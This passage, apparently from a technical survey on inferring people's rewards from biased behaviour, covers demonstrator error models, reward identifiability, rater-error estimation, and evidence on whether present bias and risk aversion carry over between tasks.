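so opposite changes in θ and every εᵢ cancel out, as they did for the painkillers. With five demonstrators and ten features, the behaviour determines at most 50 numbers, while the model has 10 + 50 + 5 = 65. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is among the best-fitting answers but not the only one, and they offer no guarantee of finding it. A shared reward of zero, with a completely different reward for each person, can fit equally well.

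They choose between these answers by penalising large deviations when they fit the model with neural networks. In the painkiller example, the sum of squared deviations is smallest when the shared value is €1.75, the average of €0.50 and €3. So the penalty replaces the anchor with the assumption that people's biases cancel out. If Ana is right and Ben is wrong, the estimate is €1.25 too high.

The method also gives more weight to demonstrators with a high βᵢ when it updates the shared reward. These people are the most consistent, but they aren't necessarily the most accurate. For example, a customer who buys Bayer every time without thinking is perfectly consistent, even if Bayer is the wrong choice.

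In a simulated grid world with five demonstrators, the method's policies did 30% better on average than those of standard inverse reinforcement learning. But Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the deviations from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel by design. In Lunar Lander, when the simulated demonstrators were both noisy and biased, the learned policy scored 28% more than the best of them. The researchers also combined recordings of skilled human players and a simulated expert in two Atari games, where their method again did better than one that ignored who had produced each recording. But the human recordings differed from the simulated ones in colour and timing, so this result may have little to do with human bias. They checked whether the inferred rewards were right only in the grid world.

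### Setting a limit on each person's error

Kim and colleagues, whose method appeared in the first section, let the observer set a limit on each demonstrator's error and keep every reward under which no demonstrator's error exceeds its limit.

An example with prices shows why this can work. Suppose the observer declares that Ana misjudges the brand by at most €1 and Ben by at most €2. If Ana's price is €0.50, the brand's value is between −€0.50 and €1.50. If Ben's price is €3, the value is between €1 and €5. Only values from €1 to €1.50 fit both prices, so the observer gets a narrow range even though neither person is accurate.

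The result is reliable only if the limits are true. If the brand is worth nothing, Ben is wrong by €3, which is more than his limit allows, and the observer will be confident in a range that excludes the truth. If the observer had allowed Ben an error of only €1, no value would have fitted both people, and the observer would at least have known that something was wrong.

Kim and colleagues measure error by lost reward instead of price. They prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new demonstrator would lose more reward than their declared limit allows.

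They also give a simple condition that guarantees shrinkage. Suppose earlier demonstrators have tried 50 combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on others. The method fixes the scale by making rewards total 1, so one possible reward gives 1/50 to each of the 50 combinations and nothing to the rest. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are all perfect, but the newcomer falls short by 0.2/50 = 0.004, a fifth of the reward for any one of the 50 combinations. If the newcomer's limit is below 0.004, the observer can rule this reward out.

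Two further theorems concern how close the observer gets to the truth. For each reward still in the set, the observer could calculate how far the truly best behaviour would fall short if that reward were correct. Call the largest of these shortfalls the gap. The first theorem limits the gap when some demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves almost optimally:

gap ≤ (difference from the best behaviour) + (declared limit).

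The difference here is the sum of the absolute changes in the share of time spent on each state-action pair. For a demonstrator who spends 5% of the time on the wrong things, it is 0.10, with 0.05 for the time missing from the right things and 0.05 for the time added to the wrong ones. With a declared limit of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.

The second theorem requires that, for every reward that would leave a large gap, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out. None of the demonstrators has to perform well, but the proof requires that demonstrator's actual shortfall to be close to the declared limit. An observer who sets generous limits to be safe will keep the true reward in the set but may lose this guarantee.

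Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, some of them useful shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short when scored by the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic with five tools, where each demonstrator knew only one tool. With all five demonstrators, the inferred reward ranked the perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 75% of the time.

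The standard method in the grid experiment used the same β for everyone, so the results don't show that using declared limits is better than estimating each person's skill. The demonstrators also made different mistakes, which is the most favourable case. If all of them had ignored the same portal, adding more demonstrators would not have revealed its use.

In their experiments, the researchers chose the limits. When the right limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and lowering them while monitoring performance, but this requires an independent way to judge performance. Limits could also come from calibration tasks. If Ben loses 8% of the attainable reward on tasks where the reward is known, the observer could set Ben's limit slightly above that. The observer would then have to convert the figure to the scale of the target task and assume that Ben does no worse there.

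### Borrowing a bias from the population

People are unlikely to have exactly the same bias, but they may have similar ones. A hierarchical model expresses this by treating each person's bias as a draw from a population distribution. An observer can use that distribution to improve a rough measurement of one person's bias.

Loss aversion is a convenient example because researchers have measured it so often. It is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and its size is a number λ. Someone with λ = 2 turns down an even chance of winning €150 or losing €100, because the loss counts as €200. Suppose λ varies across people with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a few calibration questions give an estimate for one person with standard error s. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is

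w × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean. When τ is 0, everyone has the same bias, so the person's own answers don't matter. When τ is very large, other people's answers don't matter.

For μ, the observer can use a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. For τ, suppose that calibrated estimates for many people have a standard deviation of 0.81, and that each has a standard error of 0.4. Part of that spread is measurement error, so

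τ = √(0.81² − 0.4²) ≈ 0.7.

Suppose one person's own estimate is 1.2, also with a standard error of 0.4. Then w = 0.49/0.65 ≈ 0.75, and the best estimate is about 1.39.

The observer can then use the loss-aversion coefficient λ on a target task. Suppose this person is only just willing to accept an even chance of losing €100 or winning a holiday. An observer who ignored loss aversion would conclude that the holiday is worth €100 to them. With λ = 1.39, the loss counts as €139, so the holiday must be worth €139.

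The published interval of 1.82 to 2.10 describes uncertainty about the mean, so using it as the range for individuals would be a mistake. Doing so would imply a τ of only 0.07, and the person's own answers would then hardly affect their estimate. That estimate would be 1.93, and the observer would value the holiday at €193.

The spread of published estimates isn't a good substitute for τ either. In the 2021 working paper by Brown and colleagues, the 607 estimates have a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97, and about 94% are above 1. But each estimate usually describes a whole group of participants, so their spread reflects measurement error and differences between studies, and leaves out most of the variation between people within a study.

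The mean loss-aversion coefficient depends on which studies one includes. Brown and colleagues describe two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 19 estimates from gambling experiments and found a mean of 1.31. The other covered consumers' brand choices and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Many economists still use 2.25, a median from 25 graduate students who answered hypothetical questions in 1992.

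For present bias, the choice of studies matters even more. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or something else, usually tedious work, between an earlier and a later date. The experiments measure b, the weight people put on later payoffs, where b = 1 means no bias. People were present-biased on average, but many studies could not rule out b = 1. The estimates varied substantially, and much of the variation depended on whether the experiment used money, although the difference between experiments with and without money shrank once the researchers corrected for selective reporting. An observer who wants to correct for present bias in a student's choices about writing a paper should therefore hesitate to use a prior from experiments with money.

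A population prior can also mislead the observer about unusual people. If someone has no loss aversion and their own estimate is exactly 1, shrinkage with the numbers above moves it to 1.24. Shrinkage reduces the average squared error across the population, but it makes this person's estimate worse. For someone who has answered no calibration questions, the population gives a best guess of 1.96 and a 95% range from about 0.6 to 3.3. The holiday could then be worth roughly €60 to €330.

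The observer also needs known rewards to find μ. If the most each person will risk for the holiday is €100, they may all value it at €200 and count losses double, or all value it at €100 and have no loss aversion. Watching more people accept the same gamble would not show which is true. And if someone really suffers twice as much from a loss as they enjoy an equal gain, their loss aversion may not be a mistake.

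### Raters without an answer key

When many people answer the same questions, an observer can sometimes estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing the true answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how. Its model assumes that each question has one true answer and that, given this answer, people's errors are independent.

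In a simple case, three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and rater i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If Aᵢⱼ is how often raters i and j agree, then

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

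(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so p₁ = 0.9. The other two raters are right 80% and 70% of the time. Two raters would not have been enough, because they provide only one agreement rate for two unknowns.

The full model allows more than two answers and a separate error rate for each type of mistake. The observer starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. The observer then uses those rates to improve the estimates of the true answers, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

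The equations have a second solution, in which the three raters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. It reverses every true answer and fits the agreement rates equally well. This is the same sign flip as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the observer has to exclude it by assuming that raters are right more than half the time.

Detecting a bias that all the raters share is harder than excluding the flip. Suppose they are judging which of two medical answers is correct, and all of them are drawn to the one that sounds more confident. The confident answer is wrong on 20% of questions. If the raters pick the confident answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree with each other exactly as often as before. The observer will again conclude that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but they are actually right 74%, 68% and 62% of the time.

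Asking more questions would only make the observer more certain of the wrong figures, and adding raters with the same bias would make the pooled answers converge on whatever sounds confident. With 100 questions whose answers are known, however, the observer would see that the pooled answers were wrong on about 20. As with the painkillers, the observer can't distinguish a bias that everyone shares from the truth without some evidence from outside the group.

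The model fails in a different way when there is no single right answer. Suppose three people judge whether jokes are offensive. Two share a standard, and the third uses a different one that agrees with theirs on 60% of jokes. Each person applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. The observer will conclude that the first two are right 90% of the time and the third only 58%, barely better than chance. The third person is as careful as the others, but the model treats their different values as error.

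Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, try to keep such differences. They group judgements by the reasons people give, a standard list of human values, or the raters' backgrounds, and then train a model to predict how each group would judge a new case. They report better predictions than methods that ignore these groups. Predicting a group's judgements doesn't require deciding whether any of them are mistaken. If everyone in a group has the same false belief about a vaccine, for instance, the model will learn the resulting judgements as part of that group's point of view.

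## How errors in the demonstrator model reach the inferred reward

An observer can estimate a person's planner from calibration, from varied environments or from other people, but the estimate is never exact. A small error in it can change the inferred reward slightly or very greatly, depending on which part of the planner is wrong and how many different rewards the observer considers.

### A small error in one number

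The person in the earlier example gives later payoffs a weight of b = 0.6 and is indifferent between an evening off today and a finished paper next month, so the paper is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67 evenings. If the calibration task gives an estimate of 0.5 instead, the observer infers that the paper is worth 2 evenings, which is 20% too high. The inferred value equals the true value times b divided by the estimate of b, so an estimate that is 1% too low makes the paper look about 1% too valuable.

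The percentage error grows when the assistant subtracts what the person gives up. If writing the paper uses up the evening, the true gain is 0.67 evenings and the inferred gain is 1, an error of 50%. The error also grows with delay if the person discounts at a constant rate. A person with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 who is indifferent between a reward now and one 20 steps away values the later one 2.8 times as much before discounting. An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 will infer a ratio of 8.2.

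The observer's belief about b doesn't affect the ranking of two papers that are both due next month, but it can affect how a paper ranks against an immediate alternative. A concert tonight worth 1.8 evenings is better than the paper at its true value of 1.67, but appears worse at the inferred value of 2. An assistant that chooses the paper leaves the person 0.13 evenings worse off. In a choice like this, the loss can't exceed the 0.33 error in the paper's value, so a reversed ranking isn't necessarily a serious mistake.

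### When a bound on the error exists

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person always leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability in the model. It is zero when the model matches the behaviour exactly.

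Their first theorem shows that, for any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have a reward far from the inferred one. In a version of their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer which end they prefer. The observer sees one setting, at the very top, and infers a preference for the top. But suppose people who prefer the bottom are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within an interval 10⁻¹⁵ wide around that point. They still land in it less than once in a million choices, so the KL divergence stays close to zero. Yet the setting the observer saw is in that interval, which makes it strong evidence that the person prefers the bottom.

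Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the points in the observed data. Further choices by the same person would almost never fall on those points again.

Their positive result requires two conditions. The correct model must have a single best-fitting reward, which is the true one. The policies must also be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

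average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

One step in the published proof treats a term as a KL divergence although it averages over the wrong actions. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ) be minus the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's choices when the reward is θ. The inferred reward θ̂ minimises L, so the curvature condition implies that the true reward θ* satisfies

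L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≥ (c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

The person's true choice probabilities give the lowest possible loss, and L(θ*) exceeds that minimum by exactly the KL divergence. The left-hand side is therefore at most the KL divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

The error bound depends heavily on the constant c. Suppose tea is worth 2 more than coffee to a person with β = 1, and the observer assumes β = 1.1. The observer infers a gap of 1.82, an error of 0.18, and the KL divergence is about 0.002. If the observer knows that the gap is between −3 and 3, then c is about 0.042 and the error bound is 0.31. If the gap could be anywhere from −10 to 10, the bound rises to 14 and is nearly useless, because at such large gaps the person almost always makes the same choice and the log-probability hardly curves.

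Some ordinary problems violate the curvature condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The parameter for someone who goes up may therefore be in either range, and a slight change in the demonstrator model can move the best fit from one range to the other.

They also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor γ̂. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max, it is at most

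2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)).

For two actions and rewards up to 1, mistaking a discount factor γ of 0.50 for 0.51 gives an upper bound of 0.16 on the KL divergence. Mistaking 0.90 for 0.91 gives a bound of 4.4, but even a model that treats every choice as a coin toss has a KL divergence of at most 0.69. The formula is therefore informative only for people who don't look far ahead. A similar bound for mistaken dynamics has the same weakness.

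The experimental results are more encouraging than these limits. In three simulated grids, the demonstrator could go past lava to reach a prize worth 3 or stop at a safe square worth 1. Hong and colleagues made the demonstrator increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly unaware that its moves could slip, while the observer kept assuming it had neither bias. Small model errors led to small errors in the inferred value of the prize. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position.

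The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the researchers moved the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. But they improved the model by mixing in a program already fitted to the players, and the unknown reward was a single number. Accuracy may not improve as steadily when a researcher adds one psychological effect at a time.

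### Which wrong models still give the right ranking

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead ask which wrong models of the demonstrator lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly, given unlimited data.

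An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice still infers the correct ranking of policies if the only mistake is in β, which affects only the scale of the reward. This holds even if the person's β varies from one reward function to another, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. If the observer needs only the best policy, many more errors are harmless. The person may choose in any way, provided that they sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. The student who starts late on nine papers out of ten fails this condition. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance for error.

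Mistakes about discounting or dynamics are far more damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, as long as actions affect what happens next.

The cause is potential shaping, described earlier, which can add a reward when a person reaches a halfway point and subtract a larger one when they leave it a step later. Suppose it adds 90 and then subtracts 100. At the person's own γ of 0.9 the two cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but at γ = 0.89 they add 1 to the value of the route through that point. If both amounts are a hundred times larger, they add 100, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

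The person behaves the same way with or without the loan, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor γ draws the same conclusion in both cases. Under any discount factor other than the person's own, opposite actions can be optimal for the rewards with and without the loan, and the conclusion must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Judging the result by the person's own discount factor doesn't help, because the observer then can't detect loans that cancel at the assumed factor.

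A mistake about dynamics distorts the inferred reward in a similar way when rewards depend on where an action leads. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might lead straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. One person gets 1 from each of these outcomes. Another gets −1 from moving straight right and 2 from each diagonal. Stepping right averages 1 for both people, and if their rewards for moving left are the exact negatives of these, they behave identically. On a firm floor, the first person goes right and the second goes left. If the observer is wrong about how slippery the person believes the floor to be, the inferred reward can favor the wrong direction.

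In the example of the evening and the paper, the observer inferred a single number, so the inferred reward could not contain hidden loans. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the possible rewards can remove these counterexamples. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, nobody can value the two diagonals differently from the straight step. If only one transition carries a reward, there can be no loan. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and even then the error in the model may lead to a wrong inferred reward.

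They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is safe against every small change in the observed policy. For example, someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time seems to prefer tea, but at 49.9% they seem to prefer coffee. The measure used in the proof ignores the scale of the reward, so it counts this change as a complete reversal. But a person who barely cares loses very little if the assistant makes the wrong drink.

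### When the person does not discount at a constant rate

Even a perfect model of the demonstrator may not be enough for people who change their minds over time. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who don't discount at a constant rate reveals too little about their reward to identify the best policy.

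They give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person wants to join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

Suppose a second person gets 1 from joining and −1 from exercising, with no later benefit. This person also values joining at 1, because they plan to join and go home, and values exercising at −1 once they have joined. If both people are naive about their future choices, they have the same choice probabilities at every step, so even an observer who knows the discount curve exactly can't tell them apart. Judged from the start, however, the first person's best plan is to exercise and the second person's is to go home.

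A new option, such as a gym contract that forces members to exercise, could separate them. The first person expects to exercise anyway, so they are indifferent between the contract and an ordinary membership. The second values the contract 0.5 less than the ordinary membership, so at β = 1 they choose the ordinary membership 62% of the time.

If the observer can't run such a test, the assistant has to act without knowing which reward is right. Most methods pick one reward that fits and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. The table shows the losses, judged from the start, if only the two gym-goers' rewards remain possible.

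| What the assistant does | Loss if the person wants the benefit | Loss if the person just likes joining | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds them to exercising | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves them alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops them joining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding the person to exercising is the safest of these three actions. The remaining 0.5 measures how much could be lost because of the missing information. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence when this figure is too high. However, the guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that fit. The observer uses a demonstrator model to decide which rewards fit, so a wrong model can exclude the true reward and make a harmful action look safe.

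### How a known bias can reveal more

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their reward than one who doesn't. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a person on slippery ice near a hole, with one prize above and another below. Falling in carries a penalty of 10, and the prizes are worth at most 4. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so the move doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist, who underestimates the chance of slipping, heads up when the upper prize is worth 4 and the lower one 1, and down when the values are reversed. An observer who knows about the optimism can work out the preference from a single step.

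Noise in the demonstrator's choices can also help, because how often they pick an option shows how strongly they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choices between two options, Boltzmann choice reveals the reward completely, while rational choice reveals nothing about it.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

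Chan and colleagues compared each type of bias at its best setting in 20 randomly generated environments, and found that all but one made demonstrations more informative than rational ones. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the result doesn't mean that biased people are usually more informative.

The advantage also disappears if the observer mistakes the bias for noise. Suppose a person can see only four steps ahead, and one prize is two steps away and another is six. The observer knows that one prize is worth 4 and the other 1, and considers both arrangements equally likely. The person walks to the nearer prize twice. They would do this under either arrangement, so an observer who knows about the short horizon learns nothing and stays at 50%.

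An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and no discounting treats each walk as e³ ≈ 20 times as likely if the nearer prize is the valuable one. After two walks, this observer is 99.8% confident that it is, which leaves a probability of only 0.2% for the true arrangement if the far prize is actually the valuable one. Chan and colleagues score such conclusions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Averaged over the two arrangements, the log loss is 3.0, compared with 0.69 for an observer who ignores the walks. Chan and colleagues found in simulation that assuming the demonstrator's errors are only noise could be worse than not learning from behaviour at all.

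When the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, the inferred rewards were often still much better than under the noise assumption. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't contradict this, because Chan and colleagues gave the observer a short list of candidate rewards that excluded arbitrarily large loans. Chan and colleagues also computed every plan directly, which avoided the losses introduced by Shah and colleagues' neural planner.

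### Where precision matters

These results suggest identifying the right type of bias before refining the estimate of its strength. The precision an observer then needs depends on the decision. The concert is better than the paper when b is above 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56, so an estimate of 0.60 from calibration has to be accurate to within about 0.04. If the concert were worth 3 evenings, it would be better for any b above 0.33.

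| Quantity | Effect of a small error | When to measure it precisely |
|---|---|---|
| β | Multiplies all inferred rewards by the same number | When comparing the reward with money or another person's interests |
| Weight on later payoffs, b | Changes later values in proportion | When options differ in timing, or costs nearly cancel benefits |
| Discount factor per step, γ | Compounds with every step | When consequences are distant, or rewards could offset each other over time |
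| Beliefs about dynamics | Can reverse the inferred preference | When the reward depends on outcomes the person may have misjudged |

If more calibration is impractical, the observer can keep a posterior over the planner, as in the joint posterior described earlier. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. An observer who uses the average, 0.6, will value the paper at 1.67 evenings and choose the concert. But the paper is worth either 2.5 or 1.25 evenings, an average of 1.875, so it has the higher expected value. The assistant can also see from the posterior that the answer depends on b, which is a good reason to ask the person before acting.

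Uncertainty about the type of bias matters even more. In the example with the two prizes, suppose the observer gives equal prior probability to a four-step horizon and to Boltzmann choice with β = 1. After the two walks, the observer gives a 66% probability that the nearer prize is the valuable one, instead of 99.8%. If the person is short-sighted, the average log loss falls from 3.0 to 0.74, close to the 0.69 of an observer who knows about the short horizon. A posterior over β alone would help less, because no positive β predicts that the person will walk to the nearer prize whatever the prizes are worth.

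## Whether biases carry over from one task to another

A posterior over b allows for errors in measuring a bias, but only on the task where the observer measured it. In the example of the evening and the paper, the observer took a weight of 0.6 from choices about money and applied it to a choice about work. That is right only if the person discounts a finished paper as heavily as a later payment. Psychologists and economists have checked assumptions like this by giving the same people several tasks, and they often find low correlations between tasks.

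### What a correlation between tasks is worth

Let b_c be a person's bias on the calibration task and b_t their bias on the target task. Across the population, the two have means μ_c and μ_t, standard deviations τ_c and τ_t, and correlation ρ. If they are jointly normal, an observer who knows b_c exactly should use these values for the target:

expected b_t = μ_t + ρ (τ_t / τ_c)(b_c − μ_c)

variance of b_t = τ_t² (1 − ρ²).

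Calibration removes a share ρ² of the uncalibrated variance τ_t², which is 4% at ρ = 0.2 and 49% at ρ = 0.7. The width of the observer's range depends on the standard deviation, which falls by only 2% and 29% respectively. Halving the width requires a correlation ρ of about 0.87.

Suppose b averages 0.9 on both tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one person has a b of 0.6 for money. This person is indifferent between an evening off and a finished paper, so the paper is worth 1/b_t evenings.

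| ρ | Best estimate of b_t | 95% range for b_t | Value of the paper in evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.55 to 1.13 | 0.89 to 1.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.90 | 1.11 to 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

The earlier examples all used the last row. At ρ = 0.2, the observer can't even tell whether the paper is worth more than the evening.

Copying the 0.6 to the target can be worse than not calibrating at all. When the means and standard deviations are the same on both tasks, giving everyone the population average has an expected squared error of τ², while copying each person's b_c has one of 2τ²(1 − ρ). The error from copying is larger whenever ρ is below 0.5, and at ρ = 0.2 it is 60% larger.

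In practice the observer has a posterior for b_c, with some variance v, instead of an exact value. The variance for the target is then

ρ² (τ_t / τ_c)² v + τ_t² (1 − ρ²).

An observer who works with random draws can get the same result by adding a step to Lipman and Rodriguez's method. For each b_c drawn from the calibration posterior, the observer draws a b_t using the mean and variance above, then infers the reward with that b_t. The calibration posterior should already include the population distribution as its prior. In the example, if the calibration posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05 and ρ is 0.7, the standard deviation of b_t is 0.113. Perfect calibration would lower it only to 0.107, so asking this person more questions about money would barely reduce the uncertainty about b_t.

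The formula for b_t also shows that the population average and the differences between individuals can carry over separately. If everybody's b is 0.2 lower for work than for money, then ρ is 1, but an observer who uses b_c as the estimate of b_t will be wrong by 0.2 about every person. If the averages match but ρ is 0, the population average is a sound guess for anyone, and calibrating a particular person doesn't improve it. An observer can learn μ_t by testing other people on a task like the target, but learning ρ requires the same people to do both tasks.

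### Present bias over money and over work

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, measured present bias for money and for work in the same Berkeley students. The students did dull work, transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in a version of Tetris. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. For example, each task done in week 2 could save them half a task in week 3, or one and a half. In week 2, with some of the work now due that day, they made the same decisions again. Anyone who finished the seven-week study received $100 at the end, so the timing of the work had no effect on their pay. The students also chose how to divide $20 in cash between pairs of laboratory visits, with three visits on which they could be paid.

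On average, the 80 participants in the main analysis planned to do 26.6 tasks in week 2 but chose to do 24.1 when the day came. The estimated b is 0.89 for work and either 0.97 or 0.99 for money, depending on which choices are included. The difference between work and money is statistically significant (p = 0.01 or less).

For the 75 people with complete data on both biases, the correlation between the two was −0.05, with a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.18. A cruder comparison, which only sorted people into present-biased or not, gave a correlation of 0.11. This rose to 0.24 when the researchers added data from the second half of the study.

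An observer who calibrated these students on money would also have started with the wrong average for work. The individual estimates average 0.99 for money and 0.91 for work, and those for work have a standard deviation of 0.20. Using the money average for work adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected squared error. Knowing a student's money bias exactly would reduce that error by only 0.0013, even at a correlation of 0.18.

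Money may be a poor calibration task because people can save and borrow it. Someone who badly wants to spend €50 today can use a credit card and still take the larger payment next month, so their choice may depend more on interest rates than on impatience. They can't borrow an hour of transcription in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, the students put the whole amount on one date in 86% of the money decisions, and nearly 60% of them had an estimated b close to 1. Because b varied so little between students, it can't predict much about them.

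Present bias over work carried over to a new decision about the same work. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance plan or their later revision was more likely to count. When neither choice cost anything, 59% favoured the plan. Those people had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in present bias over money. Hardly anyone would give up even 25 cents to commit to their plan.

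In a three-day online experiment, Cerrone et al. (2026) found the same gap between averages but a very different correlation. Participants chose how many transcription jobs to do at various wages, and received all their pay on the third day. Work could therefore be immediate while pay was delayed, or both could be immediate. The estimated b was 0.70 for work and 0.95 for money, the latter not significantly different from 1. A model with a single b for both fitted significantly worse (p < 0.01). The single b was estimated at 0.71, so an observer who used it would correct by nearly the right amount for work but make a large, unnecessary correction for money.

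Across 77 individuals, however, the rank correlation between the two biases was 0.77. Part of this probably comes from the study design, because both estimates depend on how many jobs a person chose to do immediately on Days 1 and 2. Suppose someone was busy on those days and chose few. They did less than they signed up to do on later days, which looks like present bias over work. They also did less than on Day 3, when the pay came the same day, which looks like present bias over money. A disturbance like this moves both estimates in the same direction, so it would produce a correlation even if the biases were unrelated.

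A cleaner test with the same data would estimate the work bias from Day 1 decisions only, and the money bias by comparing same-day work on Day 2 with same-day work on Day 3, so that no decision is used in both estimates. Until someone does this, the near-zero correlation from Berkeley is the better evidence, because the money and work estimates there came from separate choices.

Even within one kind of work, present bias depends on whether a decision is certain to take effect. Experimenters usually collect many decisions and carry out one at random. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain. A calibration task that uses the random method may therefore understate the bias in ordinary life, where a decision to put off writing a paper does take effect.

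### Risk-taking across insurance choices

Insurance records show how the same households handle risk in several real decisions. Risk aversion may be a preference rather than a mistake, but either way, an observer who estimates it in one task and applies the estimate to another needs it to be stable across both.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, studied the deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays) that households chose for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that a household is equally risk-averse in both. Many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

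This test compares levels of risk aversion, and its result depends on the researchers' assumptions that households know their true chances of making a claim and maximise expected utility. As with the bidder in the auction example, a household that misjudges the odds can look like one that dislikes risk. Risk aversion might be stable while beliefs about the odds vary from one kind of insurance to the next.

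Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (*How General Are Risk Preferences?*, 2012) avoided most of these assumptions by comparing rankings. They tested whether people who take more risk than their colleagues in one decision also do so in others. Their data cover 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company that introduced new benefits in 2004, so many employees had to choose afresh. Each person chose health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest their retirement savings.

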